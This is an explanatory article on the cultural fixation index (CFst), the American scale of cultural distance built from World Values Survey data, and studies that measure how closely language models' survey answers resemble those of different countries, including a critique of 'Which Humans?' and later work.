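# The cultural fixation index (CFst) and the cultural distance of large language models

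## Computing cultural distance between human populations

The cultural fixation index (CFst) measures how far apart two populations are in their answers to a survey. It is the share of the total variance in answers that lies between the populations rather than within them. It ranges from 0, when the two populations have identical distributions of answers, to 1, when the distributions do not overlap at all. CFst is adapted from the fixation index (FST), which population geneticists use to compare gene frequencies. *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* (Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, 2020) applied CFst to a worldwide survey of values and listed countries' distances from the United States, known as the American scale. In 2023, Atari and colleagues used that scale to argue that the language model GPT answers such surveys much as Western populations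 do.

The American scale grew out of a dispute about whom psychologists study. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan pointed out that psychologists had based their account of the human mind on studies of people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, and that the findings might not hold for anyone else. Americans make up by far the largest share of the samples. Researchers who wanted to test a result elsewhere often went to East Asia, but they had no systematic way to tell whether Japan or China differed enough from the United States for the test to be informative, or whether another country would be a better choice.

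The data come from the World Values Survey (WVS), which researchers conduct in waves on nationally representative samples in dozens of countries. Respondents say, for example, how important family is in their lives, how often they attend religious services, and whether their country should put maintaining order ahead of fighting rising prices. For each country and question, the survey yields a response distribution, which is the share of answers for each option.

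A language model can also produce a response distribution. It writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text and, in its usual settings, drawing one at random according to those probabilities. It may therefore give different answers to the same survey question in separate conversations, and collecting many such answers is called repeated sampling. If a researcher asks the question a hundred times and gets 70 replies of "very important" and 30 of "rather important", they can enter 70 and 30 percent into the same formula used for a country, as though a hundred people had replied. However, the replies may not resemble those of a hundred people, and they often have low variance, which directly affects CFst.

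### From gene variants to survey answers

A locus is a place in the genome, such as the site of the main gene for eye color, and alleles are the variants that occur there. If two populations interbred at random, each allele would become equally common in both, and FST would be 0. The less they mix, the more their allele frequencies can drift apart, and the larger the share of the variation that lies between the populations. Geneticists compute FST at many loci and combine the results into one distance.

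In the cultural version, each survey question is a locus and each answer category an allele. Social learning takes the place of mating. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes CFst as a departure from the frequencies one would expect if people learned broadly from one another across the entire population. Muthukrishna and colleagues concede that the analogy is loose because a survey answer is strictly a phenotype, an outward trait that reflects genes and personal experience as well as culture. But they add that these expressed differences are arguably what a psychologist wants to measure.

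Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath had already made this substitution in 2009 to study whether natural selection could favor whole groups because of their customs, which is possible only if groups differ enough. They computed cultural FST between neighboring countries from the WVS and found values about ten times as large as the genetic ones. Bell later supplied the fixation-index code for the American scale.

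### The calculation, step by step

Muthukrishna and colleagues first selected questions from the 2005–2009 and 2010–2014 waves of the WVS, keeping those about values, beliefs and behaviors that they judged people could pass on culturally. They dropped demographic questions, such as age and sex, and questions that make sense only in one region, such as confidence in the North American Free Trade Agreement.

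Next they grouped the answers into alleles. "Very important" and "rather important" became one allele, and "not very important" and "not at all important" became another. A midpoint, such as "neither agree nor disagree", became a third. No question kept more than four alleles, so they reduced the seven options for religious attendance, from "more than once a week" to "never", to four. They kept unordered answers separate, such as "a religious person", "not a religious person" and "a convinced atheist".

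Muthukrishna and colleagues collapse the answers because societies differ in how readily people pick the ends of a scale. Otherwise, a country whose respondents tend to say "strongly agree" would look culturally distant from one whose respondents prefer "agree", even if they held the same opinion. But collapsing also removes real differences of degree. If everyone in one country calls family "very important" and everyone in another calls it "rather important", the distance between the countries on that question is zero. The researchers accept this as the conservative choice because they cannot tell a stronger opinion from a more emphatic style of answering.

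The third step is the index itself. For one answer and two groups, the R function AnthroTools' *cultFST* implements this formula:

CFst = [w₁(p₁ − p̄)² + w₂(p₂ − p̄)²] / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of each group that gave the answer, p̄ is the proportion of the combined sample that gave it, and w₁ and w₂ are the groups' shares of the combined sample. The numerator is the variance between the groups, and the denominator is the total variance.

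If one third of the first group and two thirds of an equally large second group answer yes to a yes/no question, the combined share p̄ is 1/2. Each group's share differs from p̄ by 1/6, so the numerator is 1/36. The denominator is 1/4, so the ratio is 1/9, or about 0.11.

Comparing pairs of people gives the same value. Two people drawn at random from the combined population disagree with probability 1/2, and two drawn from the same group disagree with probability 4/9. The drop from 1/2 to 4/9, as a fraction of 1/2, is 1/9. CFst is therefore also the proportion by which the probability of disagreement falls when people are compared only with members of their own group.

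The agreement between the two routes helps resolve a discrepancy in the accepted manuscript of the 2020 paper. Its printed formula divides the sum of squared deviations by s − 1, where s is the number of groups. With two groups the divisor is 1, so the example above comes out at 0.22, and two completely opposed populations would score 2. But the manuscript gives the range of CFst as 0 to 1, and its illustration puts completely opposed populations at 1. The sample-weighted formula matches both the range and the illustration. For two equal groups, the printed divisor doubles every value, so anyone comparing a new distance with an old one needs to know which formula produced each.

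For a question with more than two alleles, CFst is the sum of the numerators for all the alleles divided by the sum of their denominators. Suppose that in one country 50 percent of the sample agree with a statement, 20 percent are neutral and 30 percent disagree, while in an equally large sample from another country 30 percent agree, 20 percent are neutral and 50 percent disagree. The variance between the countries sums to 0.02 and the total variance to 0.64, so CFst is 0.03.

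Some properties of the formula are easy to overlook:

- A gap near the edge of the range weighs more than the same gap in the middle. Shares of 46 and 2 percent give 0.27, while shares of 72 and 28 percent, also 44 points apart, give 0.19.
- Sample sizes matter. If the group in the one-third example has 3,000 members and the other only 1,000, the result falls from 0.11 to 0.086 although no opinion has changed.
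- With more than two alleles, a lack of overlap is not enough for a score of 1. If one group splits evenly between two options and the other group splits evenly between two different ones, CFst is only 0.33. To reach 1, each group must be unanimous.
- Small samples inflate the value. *Estimates of Genetic Differentiation Measured by FST* notes that the simplest estimator, on which CFst is modeled, overstates differences, especially small ones. For two samples of 20 people from the same population, chance alone produces about 0.025 on a yes/no question. For two samples of a thousand it produces about 0.0005.

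Muthukrishna and colleagues averaged the values over all questions to get one distance for each pair of countries. They then bootstrapped a 95 percent confidence interval for each distance by recalculating it 1,000 times on resampled data and taking the spread of the results.

### The American scale

The combined data cover 170,247 people in 80 countries, which are home to about 85 percent of the world's population. Muthukrishna and colleagues computed every country's distance from the United States and, as a comparison, its distance from China (the Sino scale). A selection:

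| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Singapore | 0.038 | 0.124 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Zambia | 0.083 | 0.162 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Sweden | 0.115 | 0.186 |
| Norway | 0.124 | 0.206 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

Egypt is the furthest from the United States. No distance on either scale reaches 0.3, so most of the variation in values that the survey measures is between people of the same country. Muthukrishna and colleagues warn that CFst is not linear, so a distance of 0.6 is larger than 0.3 but not necessarily twice as large.

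Japan and Hong Kong (0.090), the familiar East Asian comparisons, are around the middle of the scale. A psychologist who wants the hardest test of an American finding would do better in Egypt, Yemen or Jordan, which are culturally more distant from the United States.

The same method can compare regions. The average distance between regions with at least 100 respondents is 0.01 in the United States, 0.05 in China, 0.09 in the European Union and 0.11 in India. On average, Indian regions differ more from one another than India as a whole differs from the United States, which is a good reason to be careful with any single number for India.

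To test how much the scale depends on particular questions, Muthukrishna and colleagues removed a random subset of them, 10,000 times for each proportion removed. With half the questions gone, the distances from the United States still correlated with the full scale at r = .95, and those from China at r = .87. The typical deviation for the American scale was 0.013. That is small compared with Egypt's distance of 0.234, but it is half of Canada's distance and more than the gap between Japan and Norway. It is also larger than the confidence intervals suggest, since Japan's runs only from 0.112 to 0.119. The scale is therefore reliable for the broad order of countries but not for ranking those with similar distances. Because the remaining questions still came from the WVS, the test cannot show how the results would change with a survey about other topics.

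Cultural distance from the United States correlates with behavior measured outside the survey. People in countries culturally further from the United States donate less blood without payment (r = −.50) and return fewer lost wallets (r = −.53 for wallets without money and −.49 for wallets with money). Diplomats from these countries also leave more parking tickets unpaid in New York, where immunity protects them from fines (r = .40). Distance from China is a much weaker predictor. Its correlation with blood donation is −.34, and its correlation with wallet returns is positive and statistically uncertain.

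These correlations cover some 30 to 70 countries and are not adjusted for income. A rich country may both be culturally closer to the United States and run better blood services. The strongest correlations, from −.71 to −.81, are with measures of cultural "looseness", the tolerance of varied behavior, but those measures come from an earlier wave of the WVS. Muthukrishna and colleagues removed two other outcomes, obedience and creativity, from the final paper because they derived from WVS questions, so the looseness correlations deserve less weight than the wallet results.

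It is also unclear why the American scale predicts so much more than the Chinese one. Americans may be outliers. Alternatively, Western psychologists may have spent decades measuring the traits that stand out to them. If so, a psychology dominated by Chinese researchers would have focused on outcomes that track distance from China.

Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, tie the index more closely to behavior in a study of herders in northern Kenya. They asked 759 people from four ethnic groups whether they agreed with 49 norms, and computed cultural FST with the sample-weighted formula. Distances ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans and territorial sections of the same ethnic group, and from 0.087 to 0.215 between ethnic groups. Respondents also judged 16 stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger.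 When the distance between the two characters' groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted probability that a respondent endorsed the cooperative act fell by nearly half. Geographic distance had no significant effect in the same model, but it correlated with cultural distance at .93, so their effects are hard to separate. The Kenyan values cannot be compared with those on the American scale because they are based on norms about cattle raids and family life among herders, and CFst values are comparable only when they come from the same set of questions.

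### Why distance from the United States is not WEIRDness

Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that the American scale may serve as a proxy for how WEIRD a population is. *The “WEIRDEST” Organizations in the World?*, a review of samples in organizational research, follows this suggestion and uses a country's cultural distance from the United States as a continuous indicator of its "WEIRDness".

The table above shows the problem with reading the scale as a measure of WEIRDness. Norway is Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, yet it is culturally about as far from the United States as Japan is. Zambia is closer to the United States than Sweden is, so on this reading Zambians would be WEIRDer than Swedes.

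Each country is a point in a space with one dimension per question, and the American scale measures only a country's distance from the United States, not its direction. A country may be far from the United States because its people are much more religious than Americans or because they are much less religious. Sweden and Colombia are at similar distances from the United States (0.115 and 0.102) and from China (0.186 and 0.182), but the distance between them is 0.261, which is greater than the distance between the United States and Egypt.

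Starting from a different WEIRD country would also produce a different list. Distances from Canada correlate with the American scale at .94, but distances from Great Britain correlate at only .83. Muthukrishna and colleagues therefore advise researchers to compute the distance between the specific populations they study wherever possible. They also note that researchers may reasonably choose different questions, keep the graded answers, or prefer another statistic, and that the WVS's choice of questions may be biased. The WVS has limited data from Africa and the Middle East, and they expect the scale to extend further as more data from these regions become available.

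### Other distances between cultures

Before CFst, the most popular composite measure of cultural distance was Bruce Kogut and Harbir Singh's 1988 index. It uses Geert Hofstede's scores for countries on cultural dimensions such as individualism, which originally came from surveys of IBM staff. For each dimension, the index squares the difference between two countries' scores and divides the result by that dimension's variance across countries. It then averages these values across dimensions.

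The Kogut-Singh distance uses only each country's mean scores, so it cannot distinguish a country of moderates from one split between two extremes. Brazil and Turkey score 38 and 37 on individualism and look alike on most of Hofstede's other dimensions, although opinions in Brazil vary much more. CFst registers such differences when it treats answers as categories, like alleles. For continuous data, Muthukrishna and colleagues give a version whose numerator contains only the group means. Two groups with the same mean would score 0 on this version, even if the spread of their answers differed. The Kogut-Singh distance from the United States correlates with the American CFst scale at only .41.

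Genetic and linguistic distances are cruder proxies for cultural distance. Hong Kong is genetically far closer to China than to Great Britain, but this measure does not reflect the influence of a century of British rule. Linguistic distance based on a tree of language families barely separates Australia from the United States.

In *Machine Learning Culture*, Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025) proposed an alternative that does not average over questions. They trained a classifier to predict which of two countries a person came from based on their WVS answers, and used its accuracy on people outside the training data as the distance between the countries. They used the sixth WVS wave, with 79,700 respondents in 60 countries, and followed the American scale's allele coding. The resulting distances correlated with the American scale at .76 and with the Sino scale at .63.

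Even with that level of agreement, the two measures can place individual countries very differently. India is among the most distant countries from the United States by classification, but by CFst it is closer than Japan. Sweden is among the closest to China by classification and among the more distant by CFst. A ceiling effect may explain part of these differences. The classifier was right 90 to 99 percent of the time for every country it compared with the United States, where chance was 50 percent, so there was little room to rank them.

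The high accuracy is compatible with CFst values as small as 0.05 or 0.1 because CFst is an average over questions taken one at a time. Many slight differences, combined, can be enough to identify where nearly everyone comes from.

Liew and colleagues object that CFst measures the size of a difference but does not explain it, whereas their classifier also ranks the questions that best separate two countries. This is a fair criticism of the published scale but a less fair one of the method, because a researcher can inspect the value for each question before averaging.

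Researchers have also used CFst in the debate over failed replications. In Many Labs 2, a project that repeated psychology experiments at sites around the world, results varied little between sites, which seemed to suggest that culture was unimportant. In *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2024) replied that the samples were culturally rather homogeneous despite the number of sites. Participants from similar cultures would be expected to produce similar results whether or not culture matters. The researchers reanalyzed the project's data using each country's CFst distance from the United States. They recalculated these distances from WVS data spanning 1981 through the wave that began in 2017, and used the 2020 values for countries missing from the newer file.

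## Placing a language model among countries: the "Which Humans?" study

By 2023, researchers often described language models as human-like. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 performed at human level on some exams, and several social scientists suggested that models could replace human participants. In September of that year, Atari, Xue and colleagues objected in *Which Humans?* that people around the world differ too much psychologically for "human" to serve as a standard. To see which people a model resembles, they gave the World Values Survey to GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, and compared its answers with those of people in different countries, treating GPT as another country.

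The human answers came from the seventh wave of the WVS, which ran from mid-2017 to early 2022, mostly as face-to-face interviews in people's homes. After cleaning, the data covered 94,278 people in 65 nations, an average of about 1,450 per nation. The researchers sent the questions to GPT through OpenAI's API and collected 1,000 answers to each, so that the model's sample would be about as large as a country's. *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* (Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues, 2024) likened this practice to asking one participant the same question repeatedly. The comparison used the 262 variables that remained after cleaning.

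The main text identifies the model only as "GPT" and does not give the version, the wording of the survey prompts or the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were in use at the time, so the results cannot be tied to a particular model. The missing prompt wording also matters because Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found that changing only the tone of a prompt could move a model as far on a map of cultural values as some countries are from each other.

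### GPT's nearest neighbors

Atari and colleagues put all the variables on a common scale so that a question with ten options would not outweigh one with two. They then ran a hierarchical cluster analysis, which groups the most similar populations and joins those groups into larger ones. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay. The next closest group was Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away.

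"Which Humans?" also maps the populations in two dimensions using multidimensional scaling, which places points so that the distances on the map match the original distances as closely as possible. The original distances were Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two populations on each variable. MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, an article based on an interview with Atari, describes four clusters on this map: one Western, one more Asian, one largely Latin American, and one containing many Muslim-majority societies and some African ones. GPT is in the Western cluster. Separate analyses of six sets of questions, on topics such as happiness, trust and economic values, gave similar results, and GPT was particularly close to WEIRD populations in political attitudes.

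The researchers did not compute CFst between GPT and any country, so GPT has no position on the American scale. The study does not show whether GPT is closer to the United States than Canada is, or farther away than Japan. With 1,000 answers to each question, the researchers had the response distributions the formula requires, but they used the scale only as a published list of distances between countries.

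A further check, using principal components analysis, complicates the picture of GPT as one more Western country. The method replaces the original questions with new axes, each a weighted combination of those questions, and ranks the axes by how much of the variation they capture. The pattern was much the same as before on the first two axes, which capture 34.3 percent of the variation, but GPT was an outlier on the third and fourth.

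Atari and colleagues accept that GPT is an outlier among human populations, and claim only that its closest neighbors are WEIRD. Both can be true because even an outlier has a nearest neighbor. The main text does not compare GPT's distance from the nearest country with the distance between each country and its own nearest neighbor, which would help show how much of an outlier GPT is. It does suggest one possible reason for a gap between GPT and all human populations, which is that companies train their models to avoid harmful content, while people do produce it.

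### The correlation with the American scale

In the main analysis, Atari and colleagues correlated the average human answers in each of the 65 nations with GPT's answers across all the variables. A high correlation means that GPT tends to give high answers where that nation's people give high answers, and low answers where they give low ones. The researchers then compared these similarity scores with the distances from the United States that Muthukrishna and colleagues had published for 49 of the nations.

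The further a country was culturally from the United States, the less its average answers resembled GPT's (r = −.70). A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the countries, gave −.72. Neighboring countries share much of their history and so are not independent cases, but the relationship also held in a model that accounted for geography. With 49 countries, the 95 percent confidence interval around −.70 runs from about −.52 to −.82, so the association is clear but its strength is uncertain.

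Like the Kogut-Singh index, this comparison uses only averages and ignores the distributions that CFst compares. Suppose that 40 percent of a country's respondents agree with a statement, 20 percent are neutral and 40 percent disagree, while a model answers "neutral" every time. The two averages are identical on a three-point scale, but CFst for this question is 0.43 if the samples are equally large. Real models can also give answers that vary little. When Abdurahman and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire on moral values 1,000 times, its answers had 43 to 121 times less variance than those of human respondents. GPT might therefore match a country's average on many questions and still be far from that country by CFst.

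A correlation between averages also ignores any constant difference. If GPT scored one point higher than Germans on every question, its correlation with Germany would be 1. It is also unclear from the main text whether this step used the variables on their common scale or in their original form. In the original form, a question with ten options usually has a higher average than one with two, in every country. That would make GPT's answers correlate with every country's, although it would not by itself explain why some countries correlate more than others.

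A larger difficulty is that both sides of the comparison come from the WVS. The similarity scores use its seventh wave, and the American scale uses the two waves before it. Anyone whose answers resemble those of Americans will therefore tend to be less similar to countries farther from the United States on that scale. Canadians in GPT's place would also show this pattern, since distances from Canada closely track the American scale. That match shows that a strong relationship is normal for a population culturally close to the United States, although it is not a direct benchmark for −.70 because it compares two sets of CFst values.

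The negative correlation therefore adds little to the cluster analysis, which had already placed GPT near the United States. It also doesn't show how closely GPT resembles Americans. The correlation with the American scale could be −.70 whether GPT's similarity scores ran from .9 for the United States down to .6 for the most distant country, or from .4 down to .1.

Repeating the calculation with each of the 49 nations in GPT's place would provide a useful baseline. It would show whether GPT's line is steeper than Uruguay's or Japan's, and whether GPT matches American answers as well as a human population with a similar line does. Another good comparison would be an artificial respondent that gives the worldwide average answer to every question. If the countries culturally furthest from the United States also have unusual values by world standards, this respondent would produce a falling line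 without being especially American.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) tests its models against a human baseline in a way that "Which Humans?" does not. The study compared models with Chinese and American participants on a questionnaire about moral values and on ethical questions from the WVS, and it also compared the participants with one another. On the moral questionnaire, Chinese participants answered slightly more like Americans, on average, than like other Chinese participants, so a model that did the same would not necessarily have an American bias. The models leaned toward American answers far more than the Chinese participants did, so the conclusion that the models have an American bias still held.

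### Wealth as a rival explanation

Atari and colleagues also correlated GPT's similarity to each nation with three measures of development. The correlations were .85 for the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy; .85 for the logarithm of GDP per person; and .69 for the percentage of the population using the internet. They present these as a robustness check, since if GPT resembles WEIRD people, it should resemble people in developed, rich and connected countries.

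However, the same correlations also support another explanation, that GPT's answers follow the values that go with prosperity. GDP per person alone accounts for 72 percent of the variation in similarity to GPT (the square of its .85 correlation), and cultural distance from the United States alone accounts for 49 percent (the square of .70). The American scale may predict GPT's answers partly because many of the countries far from the United States are poor. The gap between the two correlations is not decisive, since the number of countries is small and it is unclear from the main text whether the development measures cover the same 49. But wealth tracks GPT's similarity at least as well as cultural distance does, and the study did not enter both into one model to separate them.

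Rich countries that are culturally distant from the United States would best show whether cultural distance or wealth better predicts a country's similarity to GPT. Japan is around the middle of the scale of cultural distance from the United States, so its distance predicts only moderate similarity to GPT, while its wealth predicts high similarity. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues later separated the five parts of the WEIRD label for GPT-3.5 and found that national wealth was the strongest predictor of how well the model matched a country, stronger than whether the country was Western.

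Later descriptions also state the finding more strongly than the original study did. Abdurahman and colleagues, citing "Which Humans?", write that the high correlation between AI and human answers "does not replicate when the human sample is less WEIRD". "Which Humans?" found that the resemblance declines gradually across countries, with no point at which it disappears.

### Thinking style and self-description

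Two further experiments measured something other than values. One used the triad task, which tests whether people group things by category or by relationship. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", someone may pair hair with beard because they belong to the same category, or hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. Psychologists call the first style analytic and the second holistic, and earlier research found the analytic style more common among WEIRD people.

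Atari and colleagues gave GPT a slightly reworded text version of the task, asking which two of the three items in each of 20 triads were most closely related. They ran the query 1,100 times because early trials suggested that some runs would not produce valid answers. They compared GPT's answers with data from 31 human populations. People in 30 of these had taken the task on the website yourmorals.org. Researchers had interviewed the remaining group, the Mapuche, an Indigenous people of Chile and Argentina, using a similar version of the task.

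GPT's average level of holistic thinking was closest to that of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. This is better evidence that GPT resembles WEIRD populations in general than that it resembles Americans, since Sweden is as far from the United States on the American scale as Japan is. The result does not depend on the WVS, so it provides an independent check. However, visitors to a psychology website are not a representative sample of their countries, and 20 word puzzles cover much less than 262 survey variables.

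The other experiment adapted a test in which people complete sentences beginning "I am". WEIRD participants tend to mention personal attributes, such as being hard-working, whereas people elsewhere more often mention family ties and social roles. The researchers asked GPT, again 1,100 times, to list ten ways an average person might choose to identify themselves, rather than asking it to describe itself. The lists relied on personal characteristics, much as WEIRD participants' self-descriptions do.

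Atari and colleagues make clear that this result concerns how the model describes people in general. They consider the description skewed because most people are not WEIRD. But the human participants described themselves, while GPT described the average person, so their answers are not strictly comparable. The prompt was also in English and did not specify where the average person lived. A model could reasonably have interpreted it as referring to an average English speaker, and the experiment cannot distinguish that interpretation from a mistaken view of humanity.

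The abstract does not clearly separate these experiments from the survey. According to the abstract, GPT's performance on "cognitive psychological tasks" declines as one moves away from WEIRD populations (r = −.70), but that figure comes from the WVS answers about values and attitudes. The main text gives no correlation with the American scale for either the triad task or the "I am" task.

### "WEIRD in, WEIRD out"

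Atari and colleagues think the pattern most likely comes from the models' training text. Much of this text comes from the internet, and people outside WEIRD societies are less likely to be literate, to be online, or to produce text that AI companies can easily collect. English is also heavily overrepresented. They adapt the saying "garbage in, garbage out" to "WEIRD in, WEIRD out" and warn that larger models trained on similar text will not necessarily be less WEIRD.

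"Which Humans?" mentions human feedback as a second possible source of the WEIRD bias. After the initial training, companies adjust a model using people's judgments of its answers, including judgments about what is harmful or offensive, which differ between societies. If the people giving this feedback are mostly WEIRD, the adjustment could push the model in the same direction as the training text.

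The study cannot separate these causes because it used only the answers of a finished model and did not examine or vary how the model was trained. The correlation with internet use fits the training-data explanation, but it is lower than the correlations with human development and income. The share of people online is also a poor measure of how much text a country contributes, since a small country can have nearly everyone online but produce little of the total. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on different collections of text, or to compare one model before and after training on human feedback.

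Atari told MacAndrew that the results changed little in follow-up experiments with newer models and with the questions translated into Spanish. The language of the questions is therefore a less likely cause, although Spanish is the language of a WEIRD country and of Uruguay, one of GPT's two nearest neighbors. Qi and colleagues later tested the training-data explanation more directly and found that internet-based estimates of each country's share of the training data accounted for only part of the bias.

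## Choosing the questions, the distance measure, the prompt and the model

Later studies addressed the same question as "Which Humans?" but replaced CFst with correlations, positions on a map of cultural values, or other statistics for comparing response distributions. They also used different survey questions, prompts and models. Most found, as Atari and colleagues had, that models answer more like people in rich Western countries than like people in the Middle East or Africa. The studies disagree about which country a model is closest to and what the well-matched countries have in common.

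### The questions

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) used only the ten questions that the Inglehart-Welzel map is based on, whereas Atari and colleagues had used 262 variables. The map places countries on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity and concern for the environment. The human answers came from the WVS and its European counterpart and covered 107 countries and territories.

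The researchers gave the questions to five versions of GPT, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and asked each to answer as an average human being. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20 on the map, and GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, at 0.24. Jordan was the furthest from both, at 4.10 and 5.14. GPT-4 was closest to Australia, Iceland and New Zealand. The United States was not among the three nearest countries for any of these versions.

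These results fit the triad task, which had put GPT near the Netherlands and the Nordic countries, better than they fit the idea of a culturally American model. But the map depends heavily on a few topics. Two of its ten questions ask whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, and models give unusually uniform answers to both. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), a study of ten models in 11 languages, measured how much average answers differed between countries, relative to their overall mean. For homosexuality, the figure was 0.59 among humans and 0.10 among models asked to answer as a human in each country's language. The models rated homosexuality highly justifiable in most settings, which by itself moves them toward the most permissive countries on the map.

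A different questionnaire can place a model closest to very different countries. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models Hofstede's 24-question survey and compared their scores on six cultural dimensions with those of six countries. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, were closest to the United States. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, although GPT-4 had been far from Jordan and Tunisia on the Inglehart-Welzel map.

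These neighbors are unreliable for two reasons. The only countries compared were China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States, so no model could be closest to Sweden or Australia. Hofstede's published country scores also include an undisclosed constant for each dimension, and *LLMs and Cultural Values* warns that absolute scores therefore cannot be compared. Luther and Brown chose constants that put the midpoint of each dimension at 50 and then compared absolute scores anyway. A different constant for any dimension would have moved every model along it and might have changed each model's nearest country.

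The broader pattern does hold in other surveys. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models with respondents to the European Social Survey. The models best reflected average opinions in Scandinavia and central Europe, and least reflected those in some Balkan and Baltic countries, with Sweden at the top and Bulgaria at the bottom. The gap between these two countries was larger than the gap between groups defined by any single factor other than country, such as a demographic trait. Both countries belong to the European Union, so a simple division into Western and non-Western countries does not explain the difference. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) likewise found that the main inequalities between countries appeared in both the WVS and a second international survey, the ISSP.

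Averaging over many questions can hide that a model resembles one group on some topics and no group on others. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o mini to rate how justifiable various acts were on a scale from 1 to 10. On personal matters such as divorce, abortion and casual sex, its answers clustered around those of WEIRD countries. On fare dodging, tax cheating and bribery, its answers clustered near 1, which was more severe than the answers of most countries' populations. A correlation between averages could miss this severity.

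### The distance measure

Qi and colleagues replaced CFst with the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for the order of the answer options. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one response distribution into another, where each movement is the share of answers moved times the number of steps they move along the scale. They divided the distance by the number of options minus one, so that its maximum was 1 for every question.

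*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) used Jensen–Shannon similarity, which does not depend on the order of the answer options. The corresponding Jensen–Shannon distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and, on its usual scale, 1 when they have no option in common.

Suppose that everyone in one country calls family "very important". In a second country everyone chooses the next option, "rather important", and in a third everyone chooses the last of the four, "not at all important". The distances from the first country are:

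| Measure | Second country | Third country |
|---|---|---|
| CFst, answers merged as on the American scale | 0 | 1 |
| CFst, four separate answers | 1 | 1 |
| Wasserstein distance, divided by its maximum | 0.33 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 1 | 1 |

A small difference of degree can thus count as no difference or as complete opposition in CFst, depending on whether the analyst merges the answers. CFst and the Jensen–Shannon distance also give different results once people within a country disagree. If two groups have no answer in common and each is split evenly between two answers, their CFst is only 0.33, but their Jensen–Shannon distance is still 1.

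The Wasserstein distance can be misleading for a model that favours the middle of the scale. A model that always picks the middle can never be more than 0.5 from any country, however strongly people there feel, and it will appear closest to countries whose people avoid the ends of the scale. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* found that Claude Opus 4.7 and a large Mistral model tended to answer at the midpoint, so differences in how readily people give extreme answers may explain part of these models' apparent closeness to some groups.

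Whether wealth explains the pattern depends on the analysis. Qi and colleagues found that wealth was the strongest predictor of distance from the model, using GPT-3.5 Instruct's answers to 47 questions about social values and data from 64 countries and territories. With all five parts of the WEIRD label in one regression, the standardized coefficient was −0.47 for wealth and −0.32 for being Western, where negative values mean a smaller distance. Education, industrialization and democracy had no clear effect of their own. The parts of the label are strongly correlated, and Qi and colleagues report no test of the difference between the two leading coefficients, so the evidence that both wealth and being Western predict distance is stronger than the evidence that wealth is the better predictor.

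Zhou and colleagues ranked countries by their similarity to each of five models and compared these rankings with rankings for each part of the WEIRD label. For GPT-3.5, the rank correlation was .42 for political rights, .28 for being Western and .17 for wealth. They concluded that wealth did not clearly separate the countries the models matched from those they did not.

The distance measure may explain this disagreement, but so may other choices. Zhou and colleagues considered each part of the label separately, covered a wider range of topics, and collected repeated answers. Qi and colleagues read the probability of each option from the model. Those probabilities may differ from what a model writes. *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites work in which the two disagreed more than half the time for some models. Running both distance measures on the same answers would show how much of the disagreement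 comes from the measure. Both studies found that GPT-3.5 was closer to WEIRD countries overall, so that result does not depend on either measure.

All of these statistics compare a model with a whole country, but people within a country differ. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) grouped WVS respondents by ten basic values and identified five types, whose proportions vary by country. A model could closely match one type of person and still be some distance from every country.

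### The prompt and its language

If a prompt does not tell the model whose view to give, the model may answer sometimes as a person and sometimes as an AI. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes as not at all important. Its stated reason for the second answer was that an AI does not need leisure time. Only 55 percent of its replies to such prompts were usable.

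Researchers often avoid this problem by asking for an average person's answer, but that changes the question, because the model may then be estimating what most people think, as in the "I am" task. Tao and colleagues tried ten versions of this instruction, replacing "average human being" with phrases such as "typical person" and "world citizen", and saw no systematic effect. These changes are milder than the differences in tone that Nguyen and Ahmad tested.

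Cultural prompting names a country in the prompt. Tao and colleagues found that with GPT-4o, it reduced the average distance between the model's answers and those of the named country from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. Cultural prompting brought GPT-4o closer to 71 percent of countries and territories, GPT-4 closer to 78 percent, and GPT-4-turbo closer to 81 percent.

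For Finland, however, the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o started so close to Finland that it had almost no room to improve, but that does not explain so large an increase. When it answered as a Finn, it was about as far from Finland as it had been from the average country without a cultural prompt. Switzerland, Luxembourg and Andorra showed similar increases, and the distance from Taiwan grew from 2.40 to 3.94.

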